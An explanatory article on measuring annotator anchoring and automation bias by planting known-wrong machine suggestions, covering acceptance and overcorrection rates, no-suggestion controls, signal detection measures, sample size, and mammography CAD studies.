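# Using deliberately wrong machine suggestions to measure annotator anchoring

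## What a seeded error is and what it is meant to reveal

Annotators attach labels, scores or findings to items such as sentences, photographs or X-ray images. AI developers need large numbers of these annotations to train and test their systems. In many projects, a machine fills in a label first and the annotator only keeps or corrects it, which is called pre-annotation. A seeded error is a machine suggestion that the organisers know is wrong and show on purpose, to find out whether annotators check the suggestions or simply accept them.

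Pre-annotation became popular because it saves labour. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) compared annotators who corrected the output of a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) with annotators who did the analysis by hand. Correcting was faster and more consistent, with no loss of quality. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) timed two annotators who marked the part of speech of every word. Ten sentences took one of them about 7.5 minutes and the other 11.5 from scratch, but both needed about 2.5 minutes with suggestions from a good tagger. Both felt they had concentrated harder without the suggestions.

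### Why accuracy on ordinary work is not enough

When a suggestion is right, an annotator who checks it and one who copies it submit the same label. A high score on pre-annotated work is therefore weak evidence of checking, and that evidence gets weaker as the machine's suggestions get more accurate.

*Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation*, by Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder, shows that a high raw score is weak evidence that annotators checked the suggestions they were given. Six annotators chose the kind of situation described by verbs such as "feel" and "throw". In one condition, they started from labels that were mostly right. Left untouched, those labels would have scored between 87.6 and 93.3 out of 100, depending on the batch, on a measure that combines precision and completeness. The same six people scored between 81.9 and 90.2 without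 suggestions. Someone who accepted every label without reading a sentence could therefore have matched or beaten colleagues who did the whole job conscientiously. Most of the annotators did improve on the untouched labels, so they were doing some checking, but the raw score alone could not have shown this.

The informative items are those where the suggestion is wrong. Suppose an annotator is marking names in news text, and the machine has labelled "Jordan" as a person in the sentence "Jordan exports phosphate to India". The correct label is "place". The table shows what the annotator may do, and what happens when the machine's label is correct.

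| Suggestion | Annotator's final label | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Person (wrong) | Person | The error is accepted |
| Person (wrong) | Place | The error is corrected |
| Person (wrong) | Organisation | The suggestion is rejected, but the label is still wrong |
| Place (right) | Place | Checking and copying look identical |
| Place (right) | Person | A right suggestion is spoiled |

The acceptance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that annotators leave unchanged. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls this undercorrection, and calls changing a correct suggestion overcorrection. Both should be counted, because an annotator who distrusts every suggestion will have a low acceptance rate but will also change many correct suggestions. In the paper's scoring, annotators succeeded if they marked a wrong value as incorrect, whatever replacement they typed, so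 the score did not distinguish a correct replacement from another wrong one.

A seeded error differs from a gold question, which is an item with a known answer that an organiser mixes into ordinary work to check the worker. A gold question usually carries no suggestion. An annotator who writes "place" in a blank field for the Jordan sentence has shown that they know the answer and were paying attention. Only a seeded error can reveal whether the same person would let "person" stand when the machine has already filled it in.

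### What an accepted error may mean

Most explanations draw on two ideas from psychology. One is anchoring, the pull of a value seen beforehand on a later judgement. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median of 2,250. Those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave a median of 512, apparently because both groups extrapolated from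 the first few steps.

Automation bias is narrower than anchoring because it requires a machine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a standard definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Automation bias involves relying on a system that seems competent enough to make checking unnecessary, whereas the wheel of fortune anchored people's estimates about the United Nations even though they did not consider it a source of information on the subject.

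Anchoring on machine advice overlaps with automation bias in practice, and some researchers treat it as one facet of that bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI estimate in view. They counted a case as automation bias when wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which happened in about 7% of cases. To measure anchoring, they estimated how much weight the AI's number had in the final answer. It had nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. This method requires a first estimate made without the AI, which ordinary pre-annotation doesn't provide because the annotator never sees the item without the suggestion.

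There is some evidence that annotators can be anchored by a suggestion without trusting a machine. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) asked trained annotators to review grammatical analyses without telling them whether a parser or a person had produced them, though the annotators may sometimes have guessed. One of the parsers agreed on 82.3% of words with a reference that people had built from scratch and reviewed, but on 89.2% with a reference that reviewers had made by correcting that parser's own output. Trust may still add to the effect, because when Beck and colleagues presented each suggestion as coming from an AI, people with a favourable view of AI and automation left more errors uncorrected.

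An accepted error may also have nothing to do with either bias. The annotator who left "Jordan" as a person may have been skimming, or may have believed that the sentence was about a man. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, annotators checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of the garbled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Many of the people who missed the rule errors would presumably have got those items wrong without a suggestion. Accuracy for the better of Fort and Sagot's two annotators dropped from 98.1% to 95.8% when working from a poor tagger's output, and the mistakes were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses of concentration. A single accepted error looks the same in all of these cases, so the acceptance rate has to be compared with results from people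 who saw no suggestion.

### Four sources of known-wrong suggestions

Organisers can make the suggestions up. Beck and colleagues did this in a Wizard of Oz design, where people secretly supply the output of a supposed machine. All 2,784 participants saw the same ten tables. The researchers decided which values would be wrong and in what way, and they could make the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. No other method gives this much control. The suggestions are only as realistic as the imitation, so the researchers copied the kinds of error that a language model had made on similar tables. Medical researchers have used the method too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a simulated AI that they believed was a new product. It cautions that such a study measures the response to purported advice, not to a deployed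 tool.

Researchers can also start from correct labels and introduce errors into some of them. Rehbein and colleagues built their mostly right condition this way, inserting errors by hand into the reference labels. Annotators in a pilot study had often ignored error-prone machine output, so the team wanted suggestions better than any existing system could supply. More recently, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious patients. For one group, the investigators had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. With this method, the organiser still chooses where the errors fall and everything around them is genuine, but the errors reflect a person's idea of how a machine goes wrong.

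Natural errors, the ones a machine produces by itself, avoid that objection. If the true answers are known, an organiser can select such errors and use them as seeded errors in a test. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, ran a real classifier on knee X-rays and sampled 50 images so that it would be right on 35, raise seven false alarms and miss eight cases of osteoarthritis. The organiser controls the mix but can only use mistakes that the machine happens to make. The method also depends on knowing the true answers. A panel of one radiologist and two radiologists in training later judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, and found disease in five that the public database had listed as healthy. A "false alarm" on one of those five would not have been an error. Measured against the database labels, AI assistance had raised the accuracy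 of the 51 student annotators from 60.4% to 65.3%; on the 27 images that the panel thought clear, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The panel members agreed only modestly before they conferred, so their verdict is not definitive either. Invented and altered suggestions suffer less from this problem, provided the organiser starts from items whose answers nobody disputes.

Finally, an organiser can weaken the machine. Fort and Sagot trained versions of one part-of-speech tagger on between 10 and 37,990 sentences, and accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 96.4%. This method lets the organiser adjust the overall error rate using errors that a real program made, but not choose which words are wrong. A weak tagger may also make cruder errors than a strong one, so results from a weakened model may not carry over to a good one. With the best version, one annotator's remaining mistakes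 matched the tagger's typical errors, such as marking past participles as adjectives, which are much harder to spot than the errors of a program trained on 50 sentences.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on computer aids in aviation and elsewhere, Skitka distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. People make the first kind when they follow a wrong instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, and the second when they overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. In one of Skitka's experiments, students flew simulated flights, and half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events, and students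 who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions it gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of these on average.

The distinction matters most for computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. In breast screening, readers examine mammograms and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain that the marks are meant only to draw attention to places a reader might overlook. The absence of a mark should therefore not reassure a reader, yet their case study found that CAD increased some readers' errors on some cases. They question the usual explanation, complacency, because readers who openly mistrust the software could still show the effect. A reader who has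 to rule out many false marks may run short of time and leave the search unfinished. Another may put off deciding about a borderline feature until the marks appear, then dismiss it if it is unmarked.

Text annotation has the same problem wherever annotators must find things as well as classify them. If the machine leaves "Jordan" unmarked, the annotator has no wrong label to accept and may overlook the word. Fort and Sagot note that this can happen with names but not with parts of speech, where every word gets a tag. Whether a miss appears as a wrong suggestion also depends on the display. The classifier used by Baltay and colleagues explicitly labeled the cases it missed "negative", so the students saw a wrong suggestion where a CAD system would have shown nothing.

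An acceptance rate covers only suggestions that annotators can see, so missing suggestions need a separate count. Lyell and colleagues planted false and missing alerts in the same task. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for fictitious patients, and in some scenarios the software gave no warning about a dangerous prescription and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students missed the danger in 77.8% of these scenarios and wrongly withheld the safe drug in 64.3%. With no alert system, they withheld the corresponding safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios, so the false alerts account for most of that error. But they also missed the danger in 49.1%, which means that much of the error that looks like misplaced reliance on the software occurred without it.

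## What an acceptance rate measures, and what it must be compared with

The acceptance rate and the overcorrection rate are both simple fractions:

acceptance rate = wrong suggestions left standing ÷ wrong suggestions shown

overcorrection rate = right suggestions changed ÷ right suggestions shown

Excess acceptance takes out the errors that annotators would have made anyway. It applies to one particular wrong label at a time:

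excess acceptance = P(wrong label, with that label suggested) − P(same wrong label, with no suggestion)

P stands for probability, which organisers estimate from the share of annotators who give the label. Suppose 100 annotators label "Jordan" in the phosphate sentence without a suggestion, and 100 others label it after seeing the wrong suggestion "person".

| Final label | No suggestion | "Person" suggested |
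|---|---|---|
| Person | 12 | 40 |
| Organisation | 8 | 3 |
| Place (correct) | 80 | 57 |

The acceptance rate for the wrong suggestion, "person", is 40%, but 12% of annotators would have chosen that label without the suggestion, so excess acceptance is 28 percentage points. The total error rate rose by only 23 points, from 20% to 43%, because the share of annotators choosing "organisation", another wrong label, fell by 5 points. Counting all errors together would understate the suggestion's effect, so the formula compares how often annotators choose the same wrong label with and without the suggestion.

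### Why the second term is needed

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the acceptance rate looks considerably different when compared with how often people make the same error without AI. The 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors and half recruited online through Prolific, judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4's label was wrong on four of the 20 judgements in each round, and participants also did a round without AI. The task had only two possible answers, so anyone who misjudged an item that GPT-4 had mislabelled gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.

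| Share of wrong answers | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, label shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI wrong, no label shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Excess acceptance | 14.4 points | 21.9 points |
| AI right, label shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| AI right, no label shown | 25.1% | 22.3% |

Most of the errors tutors made when the AI was wrong would have happened without it, but an organiser who saw only the top row would conclude that tutors followed the AI into error two times out of three. Chen and colleagues call the rate in the top row "over-reliance", and they report it even for the round without AI, when participants had no advice to rely on. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. By that definition, over-reliance is an acceptance rate and needs the same comparison with answers given without AI.

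The second term is so large here because GPT-4 and the participants tended to get the same items wrong. Without any help, people got about half of the AI's wrong items wrong, and about a quarter of the others. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in ten datasets, ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When one unaided person disagreed with a wrong AI and a second unaided person broke the tie, the second person chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time.

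Natural errors need a no-suggestion control more than seeded errors do. If an organiser plants a mistake on an item that almost everyone labels correctly unaided, there is almost no unaided error rate to subtract from the acceptance rate. A few annotators still have to label the item without a suggestion to confirm that it is easy.

### Where the comparison can come from

The cleanest comparison is with a separate, randomly assigned group that labels the same items without suggestions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) randomly split 290 people between a control condition without AI and four kinds of AI help, and asked them whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence than the control group before declaring a theme present.

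Berger and colleagues also used control groups to estimate how many people a suggestion had moved. In the Jordan example, 88 of the 100 unaided annotators did not choose "person", so the suggestion could have moved at most 88% of annotators. It moved a net 28%, which is 32% of those it could have moved (28 ÷ 88). By the same calculation, GPT-4's wrong labels moved about 30% of the tutors who would otherwise have been right, and 47% of the Prolific participants. The calculation assumes that the suggestion pushed nobody away from the suggested answer, but an absurd suggestion might well alert annotators to a trap. When people had moved away from the AI's answer on a case, Berger and colleagues set that case's value to zero. With few annotators per item, chance produces some negative differences, and replacing them with zeros pushes the average up. Keeping the negative values avoids this bias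 when estimating excess acceptance.

Another approach is to record each person's answer before showing the suggestion, then allow a revision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance this way, by counting how often users switch when their first answer differs from a wrong AI prediction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists related measures, including the "weight of advice", which records on a continuous scale how far a person moves towards the advice.

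Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. Berger and colleagues estimate that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of cases when it was right, and in 20% when it was wrong. Many of their datasets came from experiments that asked for a first answer. A low switch rate in such an experiment does not mean the same people would correct a pre-filled label.

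Having annotators do the whole set twice, with and without suggestions, avoids the early commitment. It takes twice the labour, and annotators may remember items from the first round, so organisers usually leave a gap and vary the order. Whatever the design, the average effect can be much smaller than one would expect from acceptance rates. In the ten datasets, people with AI advice were only about 5 points less accurate than unaided people on cases where the AI was wrong.

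### A worked case: cancers that the software missed

A study of breast screening shows how hard it is to interpret a test that has no control. A British trial had already tested a computer-aided detection program, the R2 ImageChecker, with 50 readers and 180 cases, and found no significant effect on how many cancers or healthy women they recalled. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to know what readers do when the software misses a cancer. The trial contained only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled a new set of cases with more of them.

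Twenty readers from the trial used CAD to read 60 cases, 30 of which were cancers. The software had failed on 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and leaving no marks on nine. The abstract gives the failure rate as 50%, but the main text and the table of cases both give 20 out of 30, or two thirds. The results support the table, because weighting the recall rates for the three groups of cancers by the table's counts gives averages within a percentage point of the reported ones.

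The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, while readers using CAD in the trial had recalled 76%. The software's failures could have caused the drop, but so could the choice of cases, since cancers that a program misses may also be hard for people to see. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a control group, so they had to run a second study, in which nineteen other readers saw the same cases without CAD. Those readers recalled 68%, so the cases were harder than usual, but that did not account for the whole drop.

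Six experienced readers from the second study then looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. From their ratings, the researchers concluded that six cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram, four of them unmarked and two marked in the wrong place. The remaining 24 gave these results:

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Extra misses with CAD |
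|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Marked in the wrong place (9) | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| Unmarked (5) | 33% | 54% | 21 points |

Readers made the wrong decision, failing to recall a woman who had cancer, 67% of the time when the CAD program left the image unmarked and 46% of the time when they read the same cancers without CAD. The excess is 67 − 46 = 21 points, so less than a third of the misses on unmarked cancers can be attributed to CAD. The same subtraction works for both missing and wrong suggestions.

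#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Attributing the 21-point difference to CAD assumes that the two groups of readers were alike. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they designed the second study only after seeing the results of the first. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, yet 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. If radiologists find more cancers than other readers, this imbalance would have favoured the CAD group, which did worse.

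Even when the software correctly marked a cancer, readers with CAD missed it more often than readers without CAD, by 9 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the CAD group was somewhat weaker or more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting those 9 points from the 21 would leave an excess of 12. But if using CAD makes readers less inclined to recall in general, this adjustment could also remove part of a real effect. Readers with CAD did recall fewer healthy women, 10% against 14%, although this difference was not statistically significant either.

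Removing the six "undetectable" cancers was cautious, but "undetectable" may be too strong a label. The percentages before and after the removal imply that unaided readers recalled the four unmarked ones about 36% of the time, and readers with CAD about 6%. Some unaided readers may have seen the cancer. Others may have recalled the woman because of a harmless feature elsewhere in the image, since the score counted only the decision, not the location. With these cancers included, the excess for unmarked cancers is 25 points.

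#### Hiding the failures from the readers

Alberdi and colleagues wanted the readers to treat the CAD output as they had in the trial, so they did not tell them that it would be much less reliable. The new set had 60 cases, like each set in the trial. It had 30 cancers, only five more than the trial set with the most, and CAD correctly marked ten of them, compared with 11 to 13 in the trial sets. Readers could therefore fail to notice that CAD was missing more cancers than usual, because it marked almost as many correctly as before.

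The disguise was imperfect because the number of unmarked cases, which the researchers had hoped to keep constant, rose to 27 out of 60. They give the software's specificity, the share of healthy cases it left unmarked, as 27%, similar to the trial. But their table lists 18 of the 30 healthy cases as unmarked, which is 60%. If the table is right, readers saw noticeably fewer false marks than in the trial.

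Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the new set. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Eight found the cases at least as easy as those in the trial. Five considered the marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. These answers suggest that at least some readers did not notice the failures, but half of the group did not reply.

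The readers had some reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. In the trial, each set of 60 contained only one or two unmarked cancers, whereas nine of the 27 unmarked cases in the new set were cancers. The 21-point excess was measured in readers whose experience no longer matched the software's performance, so it does not predict how many cancers CAD would cause them to miss in ordinary screening.

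#### When the same readers see both versions

The original trial didn't have the problem of mismatched groups, because all 50 readers had seen every case both with and without CAD, at least a week apart and in random order. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data. They called a decision "aided" if the reader recalled a cancer only with CAD, and "hindered" if the reader recalled it only without CAD. The effect of the software is then:

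change in cancers recalled = share of decisions aided − share of decisions hindered

A result of zero can mean that CAD changed nothing or that gains and losses cancelled out. The reanalysis suggested the second. With CAD, the recall rate for easier cancers rose by 1.6 points among 44 readers, while the rate for difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points among the six readers who had been best at telling cancers from healthy cases. The researchers chose these groups after looking at the results, and the second group was very small, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Even so, an average excess acceptance near zero is weak evidence that suggestions do no harm, and organisers should look at easy and hard items separately.

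### Measuring anchoring without planting errors

Alberdi and colleagues needed cases with known diagnoses and an unusual number of failures. Berzak and colleagues measured how suggestions influenced grammatical annotation without either. They had two parsers, Turbo and RBG, analyse 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, and relied on whatever errors the parsers made.

For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned roles to four of five trained students. One analysed the sentence from scratch, another reviewed that analysis, and the other two each reviewed the output of a different parser. This produced three finished versions of each sentence, one based on a human analysis and two based on parser output. The researchers then scored each parser against all three versions, using the percentage of words for which the parser and the finished version agreed on both the word's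 connection to the sentence and its grammatical role.

| Finished version | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Reviewed Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Reviewed RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the human-based version, but each scored about 6 points higher against a version made by correcting its own output. This gain resembles excess acceptance because it reflects the difference between how often annotators keep a label the parser suggests and how often they choose that label when the parser does not suggest it. But it covers right and wrong labels together, so the researchers did not need to know which suggestions were errors.

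About 2.5 of the 6 points also appeared when a parser was scored against the version based on the other parser. The two parsers shared some analyses that people working from scratch tended not to choose, and reviewers let these stand whichever parser had proposed them. The remaining 4 points or so were specific to the parser whose output the reviewer had seen. These effects appeared even though reviewers had to delete a mark beside each word to approve it, which made passive approval difficult.

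A higher score does not prove that reviewers accepted errors, since a parser may sometimes have been right where the human annotator was wrong. The fifth student therefore compared the finished versions of each sentence without knowing their origin. When a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser proposed, the human-based alternative was preferred in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The figure was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the approved analysis. Most of the harm therefore came from errors specific to one parser, and following the parsers did little harm when they agreed.

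Random assignment makes this comparison stronger than the one in the mammography study, but the control condition also involved a suggestion. The reviewer of the human-based version saw another student's analysis, left about 95% of it unchanged, and may have been anchored too. The experiment therefore compares the influence of a parser's analysis with that of a person's, and does not measure how much either differs from having no suggestion. The loss of quality also does not occur in every project, since Mikulová and colleagues found none when annotators corrected a highly accurate parser.

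### Separating good judgement from general distrust

Two annotators, A and B, could both accept 40% of wrong suggestions, while A accepts 95% of right suggestions and B accepts 70%. A would be much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, even though both have the same acceptance rate for wrong suggestions.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people tell a signal from noise, expresses this difference. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for faulty AI outputs. Here the signal is a wrong suggestion, so rejecting one is a hit, and rejecting a right suggestion is a false alarm. The hit rate H is 1 minus the acceptance rate, and the false-alarm rate F is the overcorrection rate.

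The theory assumes that every suggestion gives the annotator some impression of wrongness, and that the annotator rejects it if the impression is strong enough. Wrong suggestions look more wrong on average, but the two kinds overlap. Two numbers describe the annotator:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") shows how well the annotator distinguishes wrong suggestions from right ones, and is zero for someone who rejects both equally often. The measure c shows the annotator's general reluctance to reject, and is positive for someone who leans towards accepting and negative for someone who leans towards rejecting.

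| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected (H) | 60% | 60% |
| Right suggestions rejected (F) | 5% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.90 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The practical difference is large, because most suggestions in ordinary work are right. If e is the suggestion error rate, and annotators always find the correct replacement for a wrong suggestion they reject, then:

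share of wrong labels after review = e × acceptance rate + (1 − e) × overcorrection rate

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 are wrong. Annotator A leaves 40 of the errors and changes 45 right labels to wrong ones, for a total of 85 errors, slightly fewer than the machine made. Annotator B leaves the same 40 errors but changes 270 right labels to wrong ones, for a total of 310. With B, the organiser would have had fewer errors by using the machine's labels unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which language models do the checking instead of people and reject 99% of wrong recommendations but also 58% of right ones.

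Not all studies use the same convention, so readers have to check what counts as a hit before comparing numbers. Berger and colleagues count accepting a right suggestion as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive value in their paper means a tendency to reject advice. Benk and Miller apply the formulas to the task itself, where a hit means spotting a theme that is present. They found that recommendations lowered c but did not significantly change d′.

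A higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean poorer judgement. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the Prolific participants had a higher acceptance rate than the tutors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer of the AI's right answers. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 0.4 for both groups, while c is 0.90 for the Prolific participants and 0.62 for the tutors. The tutors rejected more advice, both right and wrong, but were no better at telling the two apart.

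A no-suggestion control is useful here as well. People's answers without AI can be scored as if they had accepted or rejected the hidden labels, which gives a d′ between 0.6 and 0.7 in both groups. Seeing the AI's labels seems to have made people's answers a poorer guide to where the AI was wrong. The difference is a rough estimate from averages, but it suggests that a low d′ can result partly from the suggestions rather than the annotator's ability.

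Design changes can also shift acceptance without improving judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Showing what the AI had concluded from each source made people follow its overall advice more often, whether that advice was right or wrong. This change would have looked like an improvement to someone who checked only the right suggestions and a deterioration to someone who checked only the wrong ones.

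The formulas break down at extreme rates. If an annotator never rejects a right suggestion, F is zero and its z is infinite. A common remedy, which *Beyond Accuracy* uses, is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of suggestions before calculating each rate. Zero out of 40 then becomes 0.5 out of 41, or 1.2%. With small samples, this correction noticeably affects d′. A cruder but more robust alternative is the difference H − F, which is 55 percentage points for annotator A and 30 for annotator B. Povyakalo and colleagues used its medical form, Youden's measure, to rank their readers.

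### How many wrong suggestions a test needs

Organisers usually include few wrong suggestions, because they do not want to damage their data or make annotators suspicious, so the resulting acceptance rates are imprecise. If an annotator accepts 12 of 30 wrong suggestions, the acceptance rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58% (using Wilson's method, which works better for small samples). The same result could come from someone who normally accepts a quarter of wrong suggestions or from someone who accepts more than half. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many wrong suggestions, so accepting 48 of 120 gives an interval of 32% to 49%.

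Excess acceptance is less precise still, because both of its terms are uncertain. Suppose annotators give the wrong label in 12 of 30 cases with the suggestion and in 6 of 30 without it. The estimated excess is 20 points, but its approximate 95% interval runs from −3 to 43, so the suggestions may have had no effect at all. A standard formula gives the number of independent decisions needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

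n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates with and without the suggestion. If they are 40% and 20%, n is about 80, and if they are 40% and 30%, it is about 350. Many annotators will never see that many seeded errors. In each round of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a participant saw four wrong labels, so a personal acceptance rate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Such data can describe a group but give little information about any one member.

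#### Repeated annotators and repeated items

These calculations assume that decisions are independent, which is rarely true. An annotator who accepts one error is more likely to accept the next, and an error accepted by one annotator is more likely to be accepted by another. A hundred decisions by ten people about ten items therefore contain less information than a hundred decisions by a hundred people, each about a different item.

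Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If every annotator sees the same set of wrong suggestions, the design effect for the acceptance rate is:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ₁ + (j − 1) × ρ₂

In this formula, k is the number of wrong suggestions each annotator sees, and j is the number of annotators who see each suggestion. ρ₁ is the correlation between two decisions by the same annotator, and ρ₂ is the correlation between two decisions about the same item. Both correlations are zero if decisions are independent.

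Suppose the 30 decisions in the earlier example came from three annotators who each saw ten different errors, and decisions by the same annotator had a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the effective sample is about 11 decisions instead of 30. The interval around 40% widens to roughly 17% to 68%.

Repeated items can reduce the effective sample even more, because extra annotators do not make up for a shortage of items. The 33% recall rate for unmarked cancers in the mammography study comes from about 100 decisions on only five cancers. If ρ₁ were 0.05 and ρ₂ were 0.3, the design effect would be 6.9 and the effective sample about 14. Even with thousands of readers, the effective sample could never exceed 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 17. The actual results varied widely across the five cancers. Sixteen of the 20 readers with CAD recalled the same one, which accounted for about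 half of the group's correct decisions on the five.

Comparing conditions on the same items removes part of this problem. A cancer that is hard to see lowers the recall rate both with and without CAD, so subtracting one rate from the other largely cancels out its difficulty. But the suggestion's effect still varies from item to item, so the 21-point excess is better evidence about those five cancers than about others. The same limit applies to the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which all 2,784 participants checked the same ten tables. The results are precise for those tables, but ten is a small sample of the tables annotators might see.

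Organisers can allow for clustering in the analysis, for instance with a statistical model that gives each annotator and each item its own effect. *Beyond Accuracy* adjusts its margins of error for repeated items. But for a fixed number of decisions, it is usually better to show many different errors to a few annotators each than to show everyone the same handful.

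## Whether expertise protects: wrong advice in mammography

In experiments with radiologists, experienced readers usually do better than novices when the advice is wrong, but some very experienced readers still do much worse than they did unaided. Experience should protect annotators from seeded errors, because people who know a task well can spot a wrong suggestion and need less help. However, part of the experts' advantage comes from knowing the right answer rather than from resisting the machine's suggestion, and few experiments can separate these two effects.

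Several of these experiments use BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which radiologists use to grade mammograms. Roughly, categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, 3 means that a finding is probably harmless but needs another scan in a few months, and 4 and 5 mean that it is suspicious enough to biopsy. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) points out. A wrong suggestion that changes a 4 to a 3 can therefore delay a cancer diagnosis by months, while one that changes a 2 to a 1 makes no difference to the patient.

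### Wrong categories from a purported AI

The best-known test of whether expertise protects against wrong advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

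According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced readers had read mammograms for five months on average, and the very experienced readers for nearly 11 years.

| Group | Readers | Mean mammography experience | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
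| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers did no better than random guessing among five categories. The very experienced readers were right more than twice as often, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. Dratsch told RSNA he had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers, but was surprised that they also affected the experts.

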